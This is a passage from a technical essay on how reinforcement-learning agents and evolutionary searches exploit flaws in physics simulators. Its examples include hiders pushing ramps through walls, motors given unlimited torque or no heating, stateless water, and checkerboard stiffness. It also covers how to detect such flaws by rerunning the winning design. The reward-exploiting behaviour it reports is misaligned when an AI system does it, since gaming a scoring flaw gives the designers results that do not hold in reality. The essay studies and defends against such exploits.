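The hiders also got rid of ramps by pushing them through the arena wall, which according to Dharna and colleagues required pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle. OpenAI's list of surprising behaviors, as reprinted by Packt Hub, adds that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp. Both behaviors exploit contact errors, and none of these accounts describes a repair to the contact physics. In a simpler version of the arena, both teams lost points if they took an object outside, which would discourage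 removing ramps but would not fix the error that let them pass through walls.

Accounts differ on how often hiders ran endlessly across the unfenced arena. Dharna and colleagues write that hiders always won this way, while OpenAI lists it as happening only in rare cases, and with a box instead of a wall. Baker and colleagues set a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18 m square. A game has 144 steps after the head start, so a hider that escaped could earn up to 144 points, far more than a single penalty would take away. The penalty therefore presumably applies at every step. Dharna and colleagues treat it as a backup to the new outer walls. But Baker and colleagues randomly varied whether a game had outer walls, so in games without them the penalty was probably all that kept the hiders in.

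### Full torque at any speed

Motors raise the same problem, because a simple simulator lets them deliver full torque at any speed. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues addressed this with an actuator network, a neural network that learns from measurements how a real actuator responds to commands. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, credit these networks with great performance but note that they need reliable torque measurements, which many robots can't supply. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, object that such a network combines several physical effects in a black box. They and others now write the motor's limits into the simulator as explicit formulas.

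A spinning motor also acts as a generator, and the voltage it generates opposes the battery's. The faster it spins, the less voltage remains to drive current through its windings, and torque is roughly proportional to current. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple model with full torque up to a cutoff speed *ω*c and none at the no-load speed *ω*₀. If the torque falls in a straight line between them, the motor can deliver

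*τ = τ* max × (*ω*₀ − *ω*) / (*ω*₀ − *ω*c)

A motor might deliver 40 newton-meters up to 15 rad/s and have a no-load speed of 35 rad/s. At 30 rad/s it delivers only 10 newton-meters. Power is torque times speed, so the motor produces 300 watts. A simulator that only caps the torque at 40 newton-meters would let it produce 1,200 watts at this speed, about twice the real motor's peak power.

A search uses this extra power for explosive movements. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, trained a one-legged 12.45 kg robot to do a front flip. A policy trained with only fixed caps on torque and speed completed the flip in its own simulation. When they added the speed-dependent limit, the robot rotated too slowly under the same policy and landed before completing the flip. A policy trained with the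 limit completed the flip on the real robot.

Tao and colleagues trained a 36.5 kg four-legged robot to sprint using three motor models and the same scoring terms, then tested each policy in MuJoCo under realistic limits. The policy trained with fixed caps reached a top speed of 11.0 m/s, and the one trained with a conventional motor model reached 11.7 m/s. A refined model, which also subtracts voltage that a loaded motor uses up at high speed without producing torque, led to 12.4 m/s. The fixed-cap policy was the slowest because it had the most generous motors in training and learned to rely on torque that it could not get in the test. Tao and colleagues don't report how much these speeds vary between training runs. With the refined model, the real robot reached 11.65 m/s outdoors, 6% below its simulated speed.

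Miller and colleagues adjusted the torque limits and joint friction in their simulator to match recordings from Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. After retraining, the robot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. Better torque limits probably explain part of the gain, but the friction values and some scoring weights also changed.

### A battery that never sags

In Tao and colleagues' formulas, a motor's no-load speed is proportional to the battery's voltage, which drops under heavy load. If the voltage drops by 10%, the no-load speed of the motor above falls from 35 to 31.5 rad/s, and its torque at 30 rad/s falls from 10 to 3 newton-meters. A simulator that keeps the voltage constant therefore favors movements in which many motors peak at the same time, which is when a real battery's voltage would drop most.

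Miller and colleagues left the limits on how Spot distributes power out of their simulator, and the robot's real legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones. According to *ZEST* (2026), Spot's software enforces such a limit by adding up the mechanical power and electrical losses of all the motors and cutting some torques if the total is too high. The *ZEST* researchers copied this software into their simulator to train Spot to do continuous backflips.

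A motor that slows a limb can also send current back to the battery. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) describes charging a robot's battery to 81 volts instead of the full 84 to leave room for this current. If a simulator leaves the current out, an agent can repeatedly stop fast-moving limbs abruptly without penalty. *OmniXtreme* (2026) limits torque according to speed and also subtracts points for strong braking.

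### Motors that never get hot

The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, and therefore with the square of the torque. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.49 watts of heat per squared newton-meter on the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. A hip motor produces 49 watts of heat at 10 newton-meters and 198 watts at 20. The motor produces this heat even when the joint is still and its mechanical power is zero. A score that penalizes only mechanical power therefore ignores the heat from standing on bent legs.

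Their baseline policy did walk in a crouch, although its score penalized joint power. At 1 m/s with 5 kg on its back, the robot overheated and shut down after 19 minutes. A policy trained to limit heat walked upright for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and drew 142 watts instead of 244. The comparison uses only one run of each policy, but the baseline ran in the cooler room, which favored it. The manufacturer's own controller also overheats, after about two hours without a load, so overheating alone doesn't prove that training exploited an omission in the simulator.

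Simulating the temperature is not enough, because a training episode lasts only seconds. Ten extra watts warm a motor by half a degree in 20 seconds, but would eventually warm it by about 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore calculate the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the current gait continued, and penalize the hottest ones. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) instead penalizes overheating in a simulation that tracks temperature. The resulting policy walked cautiously even when the motors were cool, which hindered it on steep slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) tries to avoid this with a second policy that adjusts the first according to how warm the motors are.

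### Instant reflexes and unbreakable gears

Commands reach real motors after a delay. Miller and colleagues measured the delay on Spot and added a 5 ms delay to their simulation. *Push the Limit* (2026), a paper about a sprinting humanoid, uses random delays of up to 20 ms.

Delay can turn a stiff controller into a source of energy. Suppose the controller applies a torque of −*kx* to a joint at angle *x*, but its reading is *T* seconds old. If the joint turns at speed *v*, the torque is approximately

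*−kx + kTv*

The second term pushes in the direction of motion. With *k* at 60 newton-meters per radian and a 20 ms delay, it cancels 1.2 newton-meter-seconds per radian of damping. A search in a simulator without delay can settle on stiff, rapid corrections that would make a real robot shake.

Some simulators also leave out the inertia of the motor's rotor, which lets limbs change direction too quickly. *Booster Lab* (2026) adds it for a humanoid robot, multiplying the rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. With a 20:1 gear, a rotor of 0.00005 kg·m² adds 0.02 kg·m² at the joint. Without that addition, a limb of 0.03 kg·m² would accelerate 67% faster than it should.

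Real gears have backlash, a small gap between the teeth, so a motor that reverses turns freely until the teeth meet again. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests that reveal backlash by swinging each joint back and forth. Half a degree of backlash at the hip lets a foot half a meter away move about 4 mm uncontrolled. In a simulator whose gears have no backlash, an agent can balance by making tiny, constant motor reversals that the gap would keep from moving a real leg.

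Wear and breakage are also easy to leave out of a simulator. Kang and colleagues' score for the flip penalized hard contacts but not the load that reached the gears. The real robot completed one flip, then broke an ankle gear when it landed in the second trial. After they added a penalty on the load, the policy learned to land on one corner of the foot and roll. The estimated peak load fell from about 21 to 17 newton-meters, and the robot completed eight trials without a failure. Eight trials are too few to show how long the gear would last.

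### Penalties and built-in limits

A designer can subtract points when an agent exceeds a limit, or build the limit into the physics so that the agent can't exceed it. With a penalty, the agent may still score higher by exceeding the limit. *Push the Limit* gives forward speed a bonus weight of 2 and excess torque a penalty weight of 0.01. If these apply per meter per second and per newton-meter, exceeding the torque limit by 20 newton-meters subtracts 0.2 points, which an extra 0.1 m/s would offset. Kang and colleagues found that because impacts are brief, a policy may overload occasionally and get a better total score. They therefore also ended the episode with 50% probability whenever the load passed a critical threshold.

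For torque, building the limit into the physics works better, because the agent then can't exceed what the motor can produce, however much speed it would gain. But the limit has to be accurate, because the search will find motions that use all the torque it allows. Kang and colleagues' policy ran the knee motor close to its limit during takeoff. A limit can also be too strict. *ZEST* reports that fixed caps greatly underestimate the torque available at the ankle of Atlas, a humanoid robot.

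Penalties suit harm that builds up gradually. *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (2025) constrains the current drawn by a robot's arm but uses penalties to enforce torque and speed limits, because exceeding them causes wear only if it happens often.

A heat penalty also has to account for each motor separately. Suppose one gait puts 10 newton-meters on each of four Go2 hip motors, and another puts 18 on one and 4 on each of the others. The second gait produces less total heat, 184 watts against 198, so a penalty on total heat favors it. But one of its motors produces 160 watts and will overheat first.

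Ségas and colleagues compared their penalty on the hottest motors with an ordinary penalty on squared torque, set as high as possible while still letting the robots learn to walk on all terrains. The table gives the temperature at which the hottest motor would settle in simulation with a 5 kg load. The real robot shuts down at about 86 °C.

| Score used in training | Hottest motor |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 131 °C |
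| Baseline plus squared-torque penalty | 80 °C |
| Thermal penalty, weight 0.2 | 72 °C |
| Thermal penalty, weight 0.3 | 67 °C |

The simple penalty achieved most of the improvement, but its margin may be too thin. The thermal policy's real gait ran 4.6 °C hotter than the simulation predicted, and the same error would bring a predicted 80 °C close to shutdown. The thermal policies also dropped three other scoring terms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new penalty.

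In the model, a faster robot gets more cooling air, so an agent might have lowered its thermal penalty by running faster than commanded. Ségas and colleagues prevented this by calculating the cooling from the commanded speed instead of the actual speed.

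## Which exploits come from simplified fluids and soft materials?

Errors in simulated water and soft materials are harder to correct than a missing torque limit, which can be fixed with one formula, because an accurate simulation has to track these materials at every point in space. *Simple Models, Real Swimming* (Michelis, Obayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that trained a robot fish in under an hour by using a neural network to approximate the water. Fine-tuning in a full fluid simulation then took 16 days, even in two dimensions. Simulators for evolution and reinforcement learning therefore usually replace the water with a drag formula.

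### Water that is always at rest

The program divides the body's surface into flat faces. If a face of area *A* moves outward at speed *vₙ*, measured at right angles to the face, the water pushes on it with the force

*F = −½ ρ C A |vₙ| vₙ*

where *ρ* is the water's density and *C* is a drag coefficient, typically around 1. The minus sign makes the force oppose the motion. Karl Sims's swimmers used a simpler version, in which the force grew in proportion to the speed instead of its square.

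The *Fluid forces* page of MuJoCo's documentation describes two simplified fluid models. One treats each body as a box and computes only drag. The other treats it as an ellipsoid and adds lift and the inertia of the surrounding water. Both are stateless, meaning they store nothing about the fluid, so the force depends only on how the body is moving now.

Stateless water is at rest again at every simulation step, so a paddle can push off the same water forever. A real paddle stirring a bucket sets the water turning and then meets less resistance. Stateless water also has no wakes or vortices, and one swimmer can't disturb another through it.

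The faces also don't shield each other from the flow. A plate 10 cm square moving face-on at 0.5 m/s, with *C* at 1.5, meets a force of 1.9 newtons. Ten such plates stacked 1 mm apart would meet 19 newtons if the program counted each plate separately, although a real stack would act more like one thick plate. A search could use this to evolve comb-shaped flippers, much as the solar panels gained from casting no shadows.

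A fluid model that includes only drag also leaves out the water's inertia. A round flipper with a radius of 5 cm, moving face-on, has to accelerate about 0.33 kg of water as well as its own mass. If the flipper has a mass of 50 g, it is nearly eight times as hard to reverse in real water as in the simulation. Leaving out this inertia favors fast twitching even when the integrator is perfect, so Sims's swimmers may have had this advantage in addition to their free energy.

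Taylor and Massey simplified the water further when they rebuilt Sims's system. Their creatures were made of cylinders with rounded ends, and drag opposed only motion across a cylinder's long axis, so a part moving lengthwise had no drag. Many of the evolved swimmers were snake-like. That shape suits the simplified water, but eels show that it also works in real water.

### Testing a fluid for free energy

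Water at rest has no energy to give, so the total power it delivers to a body must never be positive. For one face, the power is force times speed:

*P = −½ ρ C A |vₙ|³*

This power is never above zero, so the drag formula passes the test. A designer can test other formulas by trying many random motions and, for each one, adding up the power over the whole body, including torque times rotation speed.

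Writing *vₙ*² in place of |*vₙ*| *vₙ* makes a drag formula fail the test, because squaring loses the sign. A face moving outward still meets resistance, but a face moving inward is pushed in the direction it is already going. If a wedge travels point first with its front faces slanted at 30 degrees to its path, the fluid pushes its flat back forward with four times the force that resists the front faces, so the wedge speeds up without a motor.

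*Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments* (Corucci, Cheney and colleagues, 2017) contains this slip in print, because its formula for the drag on each face squares the speed without keeping the sign. MuJoCo's documentation has a similar problem in its formula for rotational drag. For a body spinning about one axis, the printed torque points the same way whichever way the body turns, so it would speed up the spin in one direction. The programs probably keep the sign, since such a large error would disrupt ordinary simulations, but a simulator that used the printed formulas would create energy from nothing.

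Simplified lift can also add free energy. True lift is perpendicular to the motion and does no work, and MuJoCo's lift formulas have this property. A cruder simulator might always point lift straight up. A glider moving forward at 10 m/s and climbing at 1 m/s, with 50 newtons of lift, would then receive 50 watts from it. Drag of 3 newtons would remove only 30 watts, so the glider would gain 20 joules from the air every second. Correct lift would lean slightly backward, and its backward part of 5 newtons would remove the 50 watts that its upward part adds.

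A model that includes the water's inertia needs a slightly different test. A flipper sets water moving and can recover some of that energy as it slows down, so brief positive power is legitimate. If *T* is the kinetic energy of the water moving with the body, the condition is

*P + dT/dt ≤ 0*

MuJoCo's inertia terms satisfy this exactly, but only because the force and the torque exchange energy in equal amounts. If a programmer dropped that part of the torque to save time, the amounts would no longer be equal.

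Gazebo, another robot simulator, computes the drag on a whole underwater vehicle by multiplying its velocities by a matrix. Suppose the matrix covers forward and upward motion, with 1 on the diagonal and 3 for the coupling between the two directions. A vehicle moving forward at 1 m/s and down at 1 m/s would then gain energy from drag at a rate of 4 watts. The error is easy to miss because each number looks like ordinary damping on its own. In a steady current, checking whether drag adds energy still works if the check uses velocities relative to the water.

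Some exploits pass this test. If a simulator applies drag to only one side of a thin paddle, the paddle gets a full push on the backward stroke and meets no resistance on the return. A real paddle can't do this without turning or folding. The exploit passes because the water never gives the paddle energy, so the power from drag is never positive. Comb-shaped flippers pass for the same reason.

### Comparisons with built swimmers

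Michelis and colleagues measured how well MuJoCo's stateless water model can match a real swimming robot. They built a robotic fish 57 cm long with a flexible tail and fitted the model's five drag and lift coefficients to two recorded swims. The model's predicted swimming speed was off by an average of 1.9 cm/s on eight other swims at different tail speeds, compared with 13.4 cm/s for a classical formula for slender fish fitted to the same two swims.

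The fitted coefficients suggest that this accuracy may not carry over to other bodies. The slender drag coefficient came out at 7.79, about 31 times MuJoCo's default, so it is probably compensating for physics that the model lacks. Michelis and colleagues expect that optimizing a robot's shape would need a richer fluid model. When they trained a controller to swim to targets, they limited the tail to five beats a second to keep the results physically relevant. The controller reached 93% of its targets in simulation.

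*Model-based Optimization of Anguilliform Swimming Gaits for Soft Robotic Applications* (2026) used a genetic algorithm to tune both the gait and the body of an eel-like robot over 3,360 simulated runs, and predicted a speed of 23.2 cm/s. The real robot was slower. It reached 21.7 cm/s, about 6% below the prediction, only after the researchers adjusted its tail to allow for known errors in the model, so the gap for the original design was larger.

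Leaving one part of a robot out of a model can change which gait is best. *Optimal control of a swimming robot based on Purcell's microswimmer model* (2026) studies a robot with three rigid links that swims in silicone fluid. The standard model has only thin links, but the real robot also has a block that keeps it afloat. When the researchers made the model's links thicker and added a sphere to represent the block's drag, the gaits that moved the robot farthest per cycle changed shape substantially. An optimizer using the standard model would therefore have found a gait that was not the best one for the real robot.

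More detailed fluid simulations help, but they still have errors. *Realizing Robotic Swimming with Unified Fluid-Robot Multiphysics* (2025) simulated the water and the robot together to optimize a fast 90-degree turn. The real robot made the turn but consistently traveled farther than predicted, so the error did not make the design look better than it was. A simulation that represented the water as particles got both the turn and the propulsion wrong.

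These studies all started from a particular kind of robot. A search over whole bodies, like Sims's, has far more ways to find shapes that the fluid model handles badly.

### Muscles and materials

Simulated soft robots often move by changing the volume of their cells. In the experiments by Corucci and colleagues, active cells swelled and shrank rhythmically. A real muscle keeps nearly the same volume and thickens as it shortens, while a real cell that swells needs a pump or some other source of energy. The program only has to change the cell's resting size. If it lengthens the resting length of a spring of stiffness *k* by a distance *a* before the spring can move, it adds the energy

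*½ k a²*

Doubling the stiffness doubles this energy. Corucci and colleagues included energy use in their scoring, but they measured it as the percentage of cells that were active, so a stiff muscle counted the same as a soft one. They found that stiffer robots evolved better gaits on land, while softer ones tended to do better in water. Stiffer robots may have done better on land partly because their muscles were stronger with no added energy penalty. The researchers limited their conclusions to the simulated world, mainly because their water had drag but no inertia or vortices.

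The stiffness of a material can also depend on the simulator's settings. Position-based dynamics, a fast method for cloth and ropes, moves points directly toward their correct distances instead of computing forces. Suppose each pass removes a fraction *k* of a cord's stretch, and the program makes *n* passes per time step. A weight hanging from the cord comes to rest with a stretch of

*s = g h² r / (1 − r)*, where *r* = (1 − *k*)ⁿ

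With *k* at 0.1 and a 10 ms step, the cord stretches by 8.8 mm with one pass per step and by 0.5 mm with ten. Halving the step to 5 ms, still with one pass, reduces the stretch to 2.2 mm. The formula does not include the mass of the weight, so a tonne stretches the cord no more than a gram does. An evolved creature could exploit this by hanging heavy limbs from thin tendons. A later version of the method, XPBD, lets the user specify a physical stiffness and largely removes the problem.

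Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, deliberately searched for errors in simulated materials. They had AI coding agents build 25 simulations of physical work, with materials such as liquids, cloth and molten metal. An adversarial agent then tried to break each simulation using only commands the robot could legally give, and it found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In a cooking simulation, the agent lowered a bowl past the edge of a counter, and the sauce stayed floating at counter height. In the audits, a tilted pan also lost most of its sauce through its steel wall.

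A policy rewarded for emptying the pan could have exploited that leak, but the audits found these defects before any training. The building agent fixed them, and replaying the adversarial agent's actions confirmed that the fixes worked. Claude Opus 5.5 did both the building and the auditing, so it may have missed some errors in both roles.

### Checkerboards

The best-understood exploit of a simulated material comes from topology optimization and involves no motion. An engineer specifies a region, the loads on it and the amount of material, and a program looks for the stiffest structure. The program divides the region into small squares, called finite elements, and decides which to fill. Such programs have often returned designs in which solid and empty squares alternate like a checkerboard in some areas.

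Many researchers at first believed that these checkerboard patterns were some sort of optimal microstructure, according to Sigmund and Petersson's *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (1998). But in 1995, Díaz and Sigmund compared the stiffness that the program computed for a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material, and concluded that the checkerboard's stiffness was artificially high.

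The error comes from the simplest kind of element, which has a node at each of its four corners. The program computes how the nodes move and fills in the motion between them with a simple formula. In a checkerboard, the solid squares touch only at their corners. A real contact of zero width can't carry a load, but the program treats two squares that share a node as firmly joined.

When the whole pattern is stretched evenly, each solid square pulls on its four nodes. Two solid squares meet on opposite sides of every node inside the pattern, and their pulls cancel exactly. The nodes therefore stay in their evenly stretched positions, and every solid square resists as if it were part of a solid plate. Because half the squares are solid, the program calculates the pattern's stiffness as half that of the plate. The table compares this with other ways to use the same amount of material.

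| Half the material, arranged as | Stiffness compared with a solid plate |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, as computed with four-node elements | 50% |
| Best real pattern that is equally stiff in all directions | 25% |
| Even half density, under a common penalty | 12.5% |
| Real checkerboard | About 0% |

Straight parallel bars also reach 50%, but only along their length. The third row reflects a common technique that allows partly filled squares. To encourage clear solid and empty regions, the program makes stiffness proportional to a power of the density, here the cube, so a half-filled square has an eighth of the stiffness of a full one. This penalty also makes a checkerboard appear four times as stiff as the evenly half-filled material it replaces.

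Using smaller squares does not remove the error, because a finer checkerboard has the same computed stiffness. Sigmund and Petersson review several other remedies:

- Elements with eight or nine nodes can represent how the squares deform between their corners. They mostly prevent checkerboards but need much more computing time. With the density penalty, they work only if the power is low enough, below 2.29 in one example.
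- Patches treat groups of neighboring elements as larger units. They weaken checkerboards without removing them entirely.
- A filter averages the estimated benefit of adding material to a square with the estimates for its eight neighbors. This works very well in practice, but it is a rule of thumb, and it is unclear what problem the filtered search is solving.
- A limit on the total length of the edges between solid and empty areas makes checkerboards too expensive. On a plate 1 m square with 1 cm elements, a full checkerboard has 198 m of internal edges, while a plate with one solid half has 1 m.

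Some programs smoothed the final picture. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because it hides the checkerboard pattern without correcting the stiffness that led the search to it. They also warn that many commercial programs smoothed their images automatically, so an engineer might never have seen the pattern.

Mathematicians have proved that the problem has a solution under some of the remedies. Ambrosio and Buttazzo proved this in 1993 for limited edge length, and Bourdin (2001) proved it for a version that filters the design itself. Bourdin also showed how finite elements can approximate that version.

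An optimal structure may not exist without such restrictions, because adding more and smaller holes can keep improving the design. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam that became much more intricate when the number of elements rose from 600 to 5,400. Unlike a checkerboard, this added detail can really improve the structure, though it may be impossible to manufacture.

### Wings and coarse meshes

A search for better wing shapes can also exploit a coarse mesh, by favoring shapes whose drag the mesh underestimates relative to other shapes. Suppose a coarse mesh gives an old wing 100 units of drag and a new one 97. With cells half the size, both have 96. If each halving of cell size cuts the error to a quarter, the exact values are about 94.7 for the old wing and 95.7 for the new one. The new wing therefore has about 1% more drag than the old one, although the coarse mesh showed 3% less.

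A turbulence model replaces the eddies in the air with formulas for their average effect, and refining the mesh does not reveal errors in those formulas. Checking whether the winning shape depends on such errors requires a wind tunnel or a much slower simulation that computes the larger eddies directly.

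## Are these exploits bugs, or the price of approximation?

Engineers who simulate things they can't safely test, such as reactor accidents, check their programs in two ways. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements to check that the equations are the right ones. Oberkampf and Trucano's *Verification and validation benchmarks* divides verification into code verification, which covers the software, and solution verification, which covers the numerical accuracy of the answer.

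An exploit can arise in three ways. The code may depart from its specification. It may follow the specification but compute with finite steps and limited precision, so that its answer differs from the exact solution. Or the equations may be so simplified that even their exact solution is physically wrong.

Sorting real cases this way depends on what the designers intended. According to the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), code verification establishes whether a program correctly implements the intended algorithms. Sims presumably intended to use a simple Euler method, and his program did so. By that definition his swimmers exploited an approximation, although Lehman and colleagues call it a bug. PhysX's limit on thin triangles is harder to classify. Someone chose the number deliberately, but the function containing it returned the wrong distance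 between two objects.

The Council also ties solution verification to quantities that the user specifies in advance. That works for an engineer studying one bridge under known loads. But an optimizer produces a new case with every candidate, so checking earlier gaits provides little evidence about the latest winner, which has to be rerun itself.

### Four reruns of the winner

Each rerun should start from the same state, send the same commands at the same times and change as little else as possible.

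Halving the time step tests for discretization error, and halving it again helps estimate the size of that error. Suppose a creature swims at 3 m/s with a step of 8 ms, 2 m/s at 4 ms and 1.5 m/s at 2 ms. The speed drops by 1 m/s and then by 0.5 m/s. If the drops keep halving, the speed approaches 1 m/s, which means two-thirds of the original speed came from the step.

This pattern appears only once the step is small enough. According to *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, a finer calculation reliably reduces error only within this range, called the regime of asymptotic convergence. Under semi-implicit Euler, a limb vibrating at 250 rad/s gains energy without limit at a step of 20 ms and still does at 10 ms. Halving the step once therefore seems to rule out the integrator as the cause, but a second halving, to 5 ms, stops the growth.

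Smaller time steps can also expose rounding errors. The body 1,000 km from the origin moves too fast because single precision rounds each 3.2 cm move up. Halving the time step reduces each move to 1.6 cm, which rounds down to zero, so the body stops. A tester might blame the integrator for this rounding error.

Some errors remain no matter how many times the time step or mesh size is halved. The checkerboards still appear stiffer than they should on a finer mesh. Kurtz and Castro point out that in MuJoCo, the gap under a sliding object also grows with the contact damping, so part of the gap remains however short the step. A score that holds steady under refinement could therefore come from correct physics or from wrong equations solved accurately.

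Rerunning the simulation at higher precision tests whether an exploit depends on rounding, but the score can also drop because the behavior is too delicate to repeat. Shifting the starting position by a ten-thousandth of a millimeter at the original precision can separate the two causes. If small shifts change the score as much as the higher precision did, the behavior is delicate. A steady score does not rule out an exploit that depends on a tolerance or NaN.

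Switching engines can reveal errors of any origin, as long as the two engines don't share them. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) trained a 270 g robot with 1 g lower legs in one simulator, then replayed the finished policy in two others before running it on the real robot. One of the replays also halved the time step and drove the motors differently, so those changes could also have caused any mismatch there. Engines can also differ in their default settings. *SKooP* (2026) reports that Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator, gives motors no rotor inertia by default, and that using this setting in MuJoCo makes the policy fail.

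Agreement between engines can mislead too. Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, in *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, call it "improper and dangerous" to validate one program against another. Two engines that both treat water as always at rest will agree about a swimmer, and both will be wrong. Comparing programs can help find coding errors, but Trucano and colleagues say that better methods should come first. One is to run a problem with a known answer, such as a falling ball, and check that the error shrinks with the time step as fast as theory predicts.

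Only physical measurements can test the simulator's equations. They work best after the reruns, because a researcher can't tell which kind of error was responsible just from seeing a real robot fall short of its simulation. One of Sims's swimmers would be hard to build, but a researcher can measure the drag on a paddle or the torque of a motor at 30 rad/s. Equations that match these measurements can still be wrong under other conditions. For example, the drag coefficient fitted to the robotic fish may not suit another body.

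### What happens when policies change engines

A policy can fail in a second engine without having exploited an error in the first. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained 100 agents for each combination of task, algorithm and engine, then tested them in other versions of the same task. Agents that learned with PPO to balance a pole on a cart scored 195 out of 200 in Bullet, where they were trained, but 26 in OpenAI Gym's version and 13 in ODE. An exploit would gain an agent little in this task, so these agents had probably just adapted to the details of Bullet's version.

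Agents often transferred better from MuJoCo to Bullet than from Bullet to MuJoCo. On another pendulum task, agents trained in MuJoCo with one algorithm scored 199 there and 112 in Bullet, while agents trained in Bullet with the same algorithm scored 182 there and 2 in MuJoCo. However, the two simulators' versions of the tasks differ in more than physics. In Bullet's version of the four-legged ant, most of the variables the agent observes are placeholders.

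*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 14 recorded motions. An attempt counted as a failure if the body strayed more than half a meter from the recording on average. The table gives the success rates.

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
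| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, and PolySim matches friction, controller gains and time steps across simulators as closely as it can. Policies still often failed when transferred between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim.

Training in all three simulators at once raised success in MuJoCo to 56%. Lei and colleagues emphasize the gain of 52.8 percentage points over Isaac Sim alone, but Isaac Gym alone had already reached 50%. Training in several engines should discourage exploits that work in only one, but not if the scores are averaged. An exploit that adds 2 m/s in one of three engines and doesn't change speed in the others still raises the average by 0.67 m/s. Scoring each policy by its lowest result across the engines would remove that gain.

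Transfer between physics engines sometimes works. In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), a policy trained in PhysX still grasped mugs well in Newton. But the test used simplified collision shapes and a standardized lift, so it left out much of the contact physics that differs between engines.

Engines give different results even without a policy. *RFW-W* (2026) describes dropping 2,257 simulated objects from three heights in PyBullet, MuJoCo, Genesis and Isaac Sim, with the same physical properties and collision shapes. For 19% of the objects, the object met the test's limits on movement and overlap in some engines but not others. MuJoCo and Genesis had the most similar results, matching for 94% of the objects, yet Lei and colleagues' Genesis policies mostly failed in MuJoCo.

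If a behavior fails in a second engine, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is an exploit. Success is better evidence that the behavior does not depend on one engine's peculiarities, provided that the test includes the contacts and forces that produce the score.

### The cases by origin

The table sorts the main cases so far. "Steps" includes meshes, and "digits" includes tolerances.

| Case | Likely origin | Test that should reveal it |
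|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Mixed: steps, perhaps also missing water inertia | Halve the step |
| Cheney's vibrating robots | Steps | Halve the step |
| Taylor and Massey's exploding creatures | Steps | Halve the step |
| Checkerboards | Steps | Use elements with more nodes |
| Sims's jumpers | Code, exact fault unknown | Switch the engine |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Mixed: digits and code | Search the log for NaN |
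| Can thrown from its basket | Mixed: digits and code | Switch the engine or its version |
| Solar panels that cast no shadow | Unknown: ray spacing or a tolerance | Add rays, then reduce the tolerance |
| Floating solar panels | Equations | Build the design |
| Box surfing | Equations | Try it with a real rider and box |
| Full torque at any speed | Equations | Measure the motor |
| Motors that never get hot | Equations | Measure the temperature |
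| Racing agent's steering jumps | Unknown: steps or a missing motor limit | Halve the step, then measure the steering |
| Ramps pushed through walls | Unknown: steps or soft contact | Halve the step |
| Agents passing through locked doors | Unknown, possibly steps | Halve the step |
| Robots that learned to fly | Unknown | Halve the step, then switch the engine |

Much of the last column is prediction, though Zhou and colleagues confirmed the cause of the can's ejection by replaying it, and Díaz and Sigmund confirmed the false stiffness of checkerboards by calculation. For most of the unknown cases, nobody has reported even a simple rerun.

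### Do the repairs come to an end?

Lehman and colleagues describe exploits of faulty software as "unintended debugging". On this view, researchers can find an error through the exploit and improve the simulator by fixing it. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The repair of PhysX's triangle limit also fits this view.

In the video game NERO, players placed walls around evolving robots to teach them to steer around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls. This was possible because of a little-known bug in the game's engine, Torque. After the developers fixed it, the robots went around the walls. Feldt's experience with aircraft brakes also led him to propose using evolution to find bugs in software. Lehman and colleagues credit his work with helping to start a field now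 known as search-based software engineering.

A story from William Punch supports a less hopeful view. Punch worked with physicists looking for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. They supplied a well-tested model of the energy between carbon atoms, and simulated evolution searched for arrangements that minimized it. The lowest-energy arrangement it found put every atom at the same point in space.

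The annoyed physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked why the physics model had not covered that case. The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer share a point, but when the team reran the search, it again found excellent energies by breaking a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues do not say which energy model the physicists used, but a common formula shows how a well-tested model can fail this way. The Buckingham potential gives the energy of two atoms at distance *r* as

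*E = A e*^(−*Br*) *− C / r⁶*

where *A*, *B* and *C* are positive constants fitted to data. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. At ordinary distances the formula works well. As *r* approaches zero, however, the repulsion levels off at *A* while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls toward minus infinity. Researchers who only study atoms at realistic distances never see this, but a search for the lowest energy goes straight to it.

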